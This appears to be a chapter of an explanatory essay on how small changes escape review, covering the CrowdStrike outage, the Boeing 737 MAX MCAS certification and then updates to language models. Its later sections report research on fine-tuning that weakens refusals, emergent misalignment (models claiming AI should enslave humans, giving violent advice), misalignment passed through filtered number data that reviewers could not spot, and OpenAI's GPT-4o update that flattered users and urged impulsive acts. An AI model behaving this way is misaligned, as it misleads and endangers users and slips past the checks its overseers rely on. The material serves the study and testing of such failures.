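| Testing | Automated and manual tests of each release | A stress test of each new template, then an automated validator for each update |
| First recipients | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters | All customers at once |
| Customer's choice | The latest version, or one or two versions older | None over timing |

CrowdStrike wanted content updates to go out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. Testing each of the day's 10 to 12 updates as fully as sensor software would have delayed them or required far more staff.

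The fault began on 28 February 2024, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. This version introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass messages to each other. Engineers fill in a template's fields to describe an attack, and the company sends out the completed template as content. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

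The mismatch stayed hidden because the 21st and last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, instead of a specific pattern. This was true in all 12 automated test cases and in the four forms that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April. The sensor did not need to read a 21st value to match a wildcard, so no one discovered that the value did not exist.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more forms, one with a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator checked the new file against the template's definition and passed it because both the file and the definition had 21 fields. At 04:09 UTC the company sent the file to its customers' Windows machines.

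The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and used the value there as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid, and because the error happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices had failed by then. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled more than 7,000 flights, according to ITPro's *Delta sues CrowdStrike for $500 million in damages*.

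Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that already had it. At first, someone had to go to each computer, restart it and delete the file. CrowdStrike later provided a USB drive that deleted the file, and then a way to delete it remotely. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of sensors were online again by 29 July.

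### Why CrowdStrike trusted the update

When a congressman asked whether someone at CrowdStrike had gone outside the company's process, Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, testified under oath that nobody had and that the fault lay in the validator. He also said the company had not treated content as code because it was "strictly configuration information".

The company had three reasons to trust the new file: the template had passed its stress test in March, the validator had approved the file, and the four earlier forms had worked. None of these showed whether the 21st field would work. The stress test never used that field. The earlier forms also left it unused because they had a wildcard there, and more forms like them would not have revealed the problem. The validator relied on the template's definition, which correctly listed 21 fields but could not show that the sensor's code supplied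 only 20 values.

Meyers (2024) writes in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that the validation process had been in use for a decade without such an incident. At 10 to 12 updates a day, that is roughly 36,000 to 44,000 updates. One serious failure among so many is a very low rate. A manager who looked only at that rate would probably have kept the exemption, even though every update went to every customer at once and could therefore have caused a worldwide outage.

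Stricter testing of the code would not necessarily have helped, because customers' sensors kept receiving new content after the code had been tested. Microsoft's certification programme, for example, tests each new Windows sensor with the content files that are current at the time. At its usual pace, CrowdStrike would have sent out at least 1,400 more updates between the release of version 7.11 and the outage. The certificate still applied to the sensor, but nobody had certified the combination of sensor and content that crashed.

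Delta's lawsuit alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tried the update on a single computer. Delta is seeking damages, but CrowdStrike's own explanation supports the claim. A crash required only a Windows computer with a recent sensor and some named-pipe activity. The validator had compared two descriptions with each other, but CrowdStrike had not run the file in a real sensor.

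The company has since added that step for every new form. It also made several other changes:

- The software that builds the sensor now checks that the number of values matches the template.
- The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field.
- Content goes to CrowdStrike's own machines first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can delay it or refuse it.
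- Two outside firms are reviewing the code, and the company has also commissioned a review of its release process.

The first three changes mainly address this kind of mistake. Staged rollout, which releases an update to a small group first and widens the release only if no fault appears, also protects against mistakes that nobody has thought of. The practice predates 2024. CrowdStrike already used it for code, and Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security firm, had begun releasing its updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed Windows machines in 2007.

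Meyers warned that delay also carries risk, because customers who wait for the later stages go without the newest information about attacks. He suggested using test machines as early adopters and holding updates back longest on the most critical systems. This is grading by the importance of the equipment, like Feltoe's labels on safety-critical valves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

CrowdStrike exempted a type of update from its full tests. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, went through almost five years of certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but its flight-control software changed during the review, and parts of the safety assessment were not updated to reflect the changes.

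The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots, using a sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the late change "greatly increased the system's ability to push the jet's nose down". The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened after two fatal crashes, described the same development in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) as a shift from a relatively benign system to a much more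 aggressive one.

The panel found that as MCAS changed, Boeing had not consistently updated the functional hazard assessment, which ranks how serious each malfunction would be, or the system safety assessment, which examines whether the design is safe enough given those rankings. Nobody had evaluated the possible effects in the cockpit or identified how the changes might add to the pilots' workload. The review of the design assumptions was also inadequate.

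Boeing did repeat one check when it revised MCAS for low speeds. After the company decided on the change in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The pilots still ranked an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

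When Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the faults that might cause that movement, such as a false reading from the angle sensor. On the two flights that crashed, a false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots dealt with the stabiliser without these distractions. Repeating the assessment was therefore not enough, because the same narrow test could produce the same ranking.

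Two 737 MAX crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. The NTSB noted that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its assessment, and that several alerts at once can increase pilots' workload.

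As with CrowdStrike's content, the label on the change affected how closely people reviewed it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing had presented it as a modification of the previous model's speed trim system, as American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports. Boeing also did not submit certification documents detailing the later change to MCAS. FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of that change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News.

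An exemption in the FAA's rules may also have contributed. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that alters an approved aircraft has to reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it was effective for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects or interactions between systems. The panel recommended assessing how every change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, in more depth when the effect is larger. Congress then tightened oversight of certification in a law enacted in December 2020.

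### The case for small, frequent releases

Many software engineers instead conclude from such failures that large, infrequent releases are the real danger, and that heavy review causes them because teams save up changes when each release needs a meeting. If a release with 20 changes fails, any of the 20 could be the cause, including some written months earlier, and undoing the release also removes the changes that worked. A team that releases changes one at a time can check the latest change first and undo it alone.

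The CrowdStrike outage partly supports this. The company identified and withdrew the file in only 78 minutes, which would have been much harder if the file had been part of a large release. But the update was very small and of a kind released very often, and it still crashed millions of machines. The newest change was also only the trigger, since the sensor had been missing a value for almost five months.

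The best-known evidence for lighter approval comes from surveys by DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that Google now owns. *Accelerate* (Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, 2018) reports the early results. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no difference to performance.

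The surveys collected about 23,000 responses over four years, but their design limits what they can establish. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably over-represents people already interested in these methods. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates. The results are correlations, and cause could run in either direction, because a company with fragile systems or a recent bad outage has more reason to set up an approval board. If boards did prevent failures at such companies, the companies' higher initial risk could hide the benefit in the survey results.

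The measure of performance also somewhat favours light approval, because waiting for a board almost by definition lengthens the time a change takes to reach users. The measure combined that time with how often teams released and how quickly they restored service. The finding on failure rates does not have this bias, which makes it more important for safety.

However, the surveys measured failure rates coarsely. In DORA's 2019 results, the top three of four performance groups all fell in the same failure-rate band, "0–15%". If outside approval cut a team's failures from 10 per cent of changes to 5, the team would stay in that band. CrowdStrike's content updates, with one known disaster in about 40,000, would also have fallen in it. The surveys also counted any change that degraded the service and needed fixing, so a slow web page and a worldwide outage each counted as one failure.

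For ordinary business software, the surveys are a reasonable argument against sending every change to a distant board. Such a board often sees a short summary and a date, and a colleague who reads the code is more likely to spot a mistake. The surveys are much weaker evidence about aircraft, medical devices or chemical plants, where the failures that matter are too rare for respondents to estimate from experience. They also don't compare teams that carry out a hazard analysis with teams that don't. A HAZOP involves a search for hazards, which an approval signature does not, although both are outside scrutiny.

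### What tests, staged rollout and rollback can replace

An automated regression test checks for regressions, which are cases that the old version of a system handled correctly and the new version does not. The team stores a set of cases with the right answers, and a computer runs them all after every change, however the change is labeled. This can replace much of a reviewer's routine work, and it applies to every type of update with little extra effort.

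The tests cover only the cases and answers that someone thought of. CrowdStrike's 12 cases all had a wildcard in the same place, and Boeing's simulator test left out the false sensor reading. Engineers can widen the search with fuzz testing, in which a computer tries large numbers of random or malformed inputs, as CrowdStrike has now done for the named-pipe template. Fuzz testing is good at finding crashes, but it cannot detect a wrong answer unless somebody has specified the right one. The MCAS software did not crash when it received a false reading. It carried out its instructions, and only an analysis of the whole aircraft could establish that they were dangerous.

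Staged rollout can find faults that nobody predicted, provided they are common enough to appear in the first group. CrowdStrike's file, for example, would have crashed the first few machines. But if a fault affects 1 machine in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 machines has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that fails. For a 95 per cent chance, the company needs about 30,000 machines and should expect three of them to fail. Three crashes are acceptable as a way to find a fault in laptops, but not in aircraft.

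Somebody also has to recognise the first failure. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft had the same false reading and unwanted nose-down movements. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. The NTSB's account of what the captain then told an engineer lists the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light but not the stabiliser movements, and the aircraft flew again with the fault.

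Rollback means returning a system to its previous version. It limits how long a fault lasts, so a team that can roll back quickly can accept more uncertainty about each change. But it works only if the machine can still receive the old version, which is why withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that CrowdStrike's update had already crashed. Rollback also cannot reverse what the system has already done outside itself, such as paying the wrong person or giving a patient too much of a drug.

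A team can release an update in stages without an advance review if faults show up quickly, the first users can tolerate them, and the old version can be restored. Where a single failure could kill someone, the team has to look for the hazard before anyone uses the update, even if it changes only one number in a settings file. The same team might reasonably release changes to its booking website 20 times a day but send every change to its dosing software for a hazard analysis.

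## How small updates alter the behaviour of learned models

A learned model is a program that uses a large set of numbers called weights, which a computer has adjusted in small steps to improve the program's answers to a set of training examples. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. An engineer who changes one number in a settings file can usually look up which part of the program reads it, but has no similar way to look up what a weight does.

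A developer who wanted to exempt small updates to a learned model from safety review could set a limit on the number of training examples, altered weights, or changed lines in the model's written instructions. These are easy to count, but none reliably indicates how much the model's behaviour will change.

### Why one adjustment affects many answers

Suppose a spam filter adds up points for the words in an email and blocks anything that scores 5 or more. "Urgent" and "overdue" score 3 each, and "invoice" scores 1. A scam about an urgent invoice scores 4 and gets through, so the owner trains the filter on that one email, which raises "invoice" to 2 and changes no other score. The filter now blocks the scam, but it also blocks an accountant's honest reminder about an overdue invoice, which used to score 4 and now scores 5.

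With a filter this simple, the owner could search for every email that contains "invoice". In a language model, most weights contribute to a huge range of answers, and the effect of each weight depends on the others. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen task, adjusts the weights to improve the answers in the new examples. It does not protect the model's other answers unless the developer adds a way to do so. A change in behaviour on inputs that the developer did not intend to affect is called an out-of-scope change.

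The number of altered weights is a poor measure partly because it depends on how one counts. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter, to combine with them. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, or 25 million. The smallest kind of adapter consists of one column of 5,000 numbers and one row of 5,000. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row gives 25 million adjustments. The developer has trained only 10,000 numbers, equal to 0.04 per cent of the weights in the grid, but may have shifted every one of those weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, used risky financial advice to train an adapter of this kind for a model with 14 billion weights, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

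### Regression rate and disagreement rate

Developers often compare two versions by accuracy, the share of test cases that each gets right. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one 920. Comparing the versions case by case gives more detail:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
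| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

A model tested on 1,000 cases might improve from 90 to 92 per cent accuracy because its new version fixes 70 errors but gets 50 cases wrong that the old version got right. Researchers on model updates call these 50 regressions negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide regressions by the total number of cases, which gives a regression rate of 5 per cent. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 5.6 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the new version's errors that are regressions, which here is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent.

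The change in average accuracy does not show this because it depends only on the difference between the number of fixes and the number of regressions. On 1,000 cases, an update from 90 to 92 per cent could involve anywhere from 0 to 80 regressions. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would be about 72 (0.9 × 0.08 × 1,000). The 50 regressions in the example are therefore closer to the number expected from two unrelated models than to the zero expected from a copy of the old model with some errors fixed.

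People also adapt to the version they have. A pharmacist who knows that the old version was weak on rare drugs will check those answers, but has no reason to start checking answers about common drugs. And the regressions may be concentrated in one subject. If the old version answered all 60 questions on children's doses correctly and 50 of the regressions fall among them, accuracy on that subject drops to 17 per cent while overall accuracy improves.

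The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two versions give different answers. In the example it is at least 12 per cent, from the 50 broken and 70 fixed cases. It could reach 15 per cent if the versions also gave different wrong answers to all 30 cases that both got wrong. A developer can measure disagreement on real requests because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but the rate does not show which version is better. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same input. The developer has to measure how often this happens first, or turn the randomness off.

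### Regressions in ordinary updates

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found regressions throughout their tests of language classifiers, even after the slightest changes to the training process. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found them when newer language models replaced older ones, at rates above 60 per cent on some tasks. The highest rates need some caution because, in tasks such as summarising, where a model receives a continuous score, a slightly lower score can count as a regression even if no reader would notice the difference. *MUSCLE* also reports more regressions where the overall improvement was smaller, so a small change in average performance does not imply a small change in behaviour.

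Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of freely available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They turned off the randomness, so each model always gave the same answer. Some of their results, on one multiple-choice test and two mathematics tests, are as follows:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before the update | Wrong after it |
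|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

Of the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the new Qwen model got 365 wrong that the old model had answered correctly, and about 428 right that the old model had missed. Some of the 365 losses must be lucky guesses that the new model did not repeat. If the old model either knew an answer or guessed evenly among ten options, about 195 of its 1,245 right answers were luck, too few to account for all the losses. Luck probably explains more than that, because models often narrow the choice to two or three options. But Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence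 only partly predicted which answers would go wrong, and that it was a weaker predictor in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

After the same Qwen update, the model lost 29 per cent of its right answers on one test but under 3 per cent on the school mathematics test, so "a new version of Qwen" is too broad a category to have one level of risk.

Developers can reduce regressions by training the new version to imitate the old one's correct answers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes another method, blending the two versions' weights, which cut regressions to as little as a third while keeping the improvement in accuracy. A developer can also keep the old version and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. When Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 per cent of requests in three settings, accuracy clearly improved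 in only one, because the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

All these methods depend on a test that covers the relevant behaviour. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how a new version of a model may classify an ordinary input correctly but fail on a deliberately distorted copy that the old version classified correctly. An accuracy test on ordinary inputs would miss that regression.

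### Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi and colleagues, reported that customers could unintentionally weaken the safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used datasets, though fine-tuning on harmful examples weakened it more.

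Later research suggests a reason. According to Rao and colleagues, a 2024 study found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Fine-tuning a model to answer customers more directly may change those words, even though none of the training examples concerns safety.

In February 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported a wider effect, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment to warn the user. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans or giving violent advice. The original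 GPT-4o gave no such answers, while a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

The comparison models suggest that general damage from fine-tuning did not cause the result. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The two insecure-code training sets contained identical programs and differed only in the requests, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers. Someone who screened those two sets by counting examples or scanning the code for flaws would have rated them the same.

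The usual safety test could also miss the problem, because the model fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Rao and colleagues' financial model likewise showed no strong sign of trouble on a standard test of harmful requests, but it misbehaved when people asked it innocent questions.

Reading the training data may not reveal how an update will change a model's behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a reviewer who read every line of the data would have seen only ordinary numbers.

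### How often narrow training has broad effects

The 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with their own set of 240 sentences for the models to complete. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

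GPT-4o again became misaligned, but most of the 12 freely available models did not. Each of the 12 was trained twice with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Two models became misaligned in both runs, and three in only one. For those three, a developer who tested the model from one run and released the model from the other could have released a misaligned model after a clean test.

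All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice. That test is less informative because some of the unfinished sentences also concerned human safety, so a model could do badly on them by applying its medical training fairly directly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides better evidence that training on bad advice has broader effects than training on code. It used 168 questions from outside the training subject, and models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

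In the broadest comparison so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they measured how far the model had moved from its old rate, *r*, towards the worst possible rate:

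(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r*′ is the rate after fine-tuning. A rise from 10 to 28 per cent, for example, scores 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate of bad behaviour rose from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also did 6.7 points worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's unusual design may have protected it, because the adapter could alter only some of the parts that a similar adapter would alter in other models.

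The same experiment provides the best evidence that many updates change little outside their target. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same questions with good answers, using the same adapter settings and random seed. These models' scores stayed near zero. Fine-tuning a model on accurate answers to customers' questions is therefore much less likely to cause broad misbehaviour than the headline experiments might suggest. It could still weaken the model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found, or cause ordinary regressions.

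A single overall score can hide these shifts, much as average accuracy can hide regressions. On the original eight questions, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, but their score for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The eight questions were still a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change.

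### What determines the effect

The content of the answers seems to matter most, since good and bad answers to the same questions had such different effects. But researchers cannot yet predict from a dataset how broadly it will change a model's behaviour. Some think that harmful examples strengthen a villainous character the model had already learned from its original training text. Others emphasise what the examples imply about the user's purpose, or the training process itself. The two groups have mostly tested their explanations on different models and data.

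The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger effect in larger models, and insecure code had a consistent effect only in those above roughly 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, and their most affected model, Ministral, had only 14 billion. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second study included no model above 70 billion weights and most of its datasets were not code. Still, a rule that exempted models below a size chosen from the code experiments would have exempted Ministral.

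Misbehaviour is also more likely when a request resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number sequences that another model had written after being told to be evil. The fine-tuned model misbehaved most when their questions used the format of the training examples. A test in plain conversation could therefore underestimate the risk for customers who use the model in that format.

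Developers may eventually be able to predict some of this before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models as they processed the test questions before fine-tuning, and could predict from these recordings how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. This might help a screener choose which questions to test first, but somebody would still have to think of the questions.

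### Countermeasures and their limits

Stopping training early is the simplest countermeasure against misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as they trained it on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task after 8 steps, or about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment. By the end of training, after about 5,400 examples, it was badly misaligned. In 5 of the 7 affected runs, they found a saved copy that kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance without significant misalignment.

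The number of examples matters within a single training run, but it does not set a general limit, since several models stayed aligned after all 5,400 examples. On medical advice, no saved copy both stayed aligned and kept 90 per cent of the task performance. "No significant misalignment" means only that 720 responses from each model showed no clear difference, so a rare but serious failure could go undetected.

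Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early is a solution to misalignment. In their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, skill at the coding task kept improving as misalignment grew, so stopping early would give up some of that skill. The disagreement over early stopping is partly about how much skill a developer is willing to lose.

Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's online service may have no access to saved copies. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the size of each training step to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Both versions used the same data, so counting examples would not reveal the difference.

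Training a model on good examples can also appear to repair it more than it does. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

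Other countermeasures may hide the problem. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In one test, this method cut misaligned answers from about 20 to 3 per cent, but suitable prompts could still bring the behaviour back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in tests of three countermeasures, misalignment persisted in certain contexts, some of them entirely harmless. The countermeasures reduced the rate even in those contexts, so they were worth having, but a clean result on the standard questions would have been misleading.

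### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model's answers also depend on the system around it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) therefore argue in *RADE* that developers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including the documents it looks up, its memory of earlier conversations, its tools and the rules that decide which model handles a request. They support this with argument rather than measurements. If someone replaces a shop's returns policy with an outdated copy, for example, the same model will give customers the wrong deadline. If someone connects a tool that issues refunds, a mistake that previously affected only the model's answer can now cause a wrong payment.

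Betley and colleagues measured the effect of adding one line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The line, "Answer with a JSON", asks for a format that programs can read easily, and a company could add it just to connect the model to another program. Adding it significantly raised the rate of misaligned answers from the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on insecure code. The line is harmless by itself, and the fine-tuned model may have passed its tests without it, so this is the kind of interaction that screeners miss when they look at one change at a time.

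Compression makes a model cheaper to run, often by storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. Reducing precision this way can alter nearly every weight while barely changing average accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models with similar accuracy to the originals could behave quite differently, because some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Treating a compressed model as a replacement in kind because its average accuracy matches the original's would repeat the mistake in the 90 to 92 per cent example.

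The software that serves a model to users can also change the model's answers. Abbas and colleagues warn that an overloaded system might cut off the beginning of a long conversation or skip a check on the answer. If a patient mentioned an allergy at the start, the model would recommend a drug without that information. Extra traffic could cause this even without an update.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a fault in how its system assigned requests to servers. From 5 August 2025, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which made some answers worse. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system shared work among its servers, and in the worst hour on 31 August the fault affected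 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude's coding tool during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

These percentages count misdirected requests, many of which may still have received acceptable answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Two other faults overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the cause harder to find. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

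## Which AI model updates developers and laws send to review

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update had gone through review without an exemption. OpenAI had tested it in several ways, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

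### What OpenAI checked before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's review had four main parts. Automated tests on stored questions, which the company calls offline evaluations, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as the company intended. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. OpenAI looked at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and use of the model.

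OpenAI reserved two further checks for models that might be among the most capable or for risky new products. One tested for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons. The other was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An update to the model's personality would not necessarily have received either check. OpenAI also tested its models for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to launch.

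OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published principles discouraged it, staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A safety test built around malicious users checks whether the model refuses a dangerous request, so it would not detect a model that tells an ordinary user that a reckless plan is brilliant.

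OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update because users had responded well.

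Users' approval is a poor test for flattery, because it pleases the person who receives it. These users rated the faulty answers highly, so a larger A/B test would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

### How the changes may have combined

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For such updates, its engineers often test many minor adjustments separately, then merge them into one model and evaluate it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

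The sycophancy probably arose through reinforcement learning, training in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the developer decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

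Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. In this invented example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. Engineers then test another new signal separately, with the same scores and weight as the ratings, and get the same result. When they add both new signals together, the primary signal counts for only 60 per cent, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

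Changes also interacted at the French oil depot, where valve struts and poor drainage together sank a tank roof. But OpenAI's engineers tested the combined version before release. Testing changes together is therefore not enough unless a test measures the behaviour that the combination affects.

OpenAI did not announce the release in advance because it expected "a fairly subtle update". It does not explain why it expected this, but the adjustments were probably small, each had looked good individually, and the combined model had done well on the tests. The company could not have learned from any of this how differently the model would treat someone in distress.

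By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also promised to announce updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and list their known limitations.

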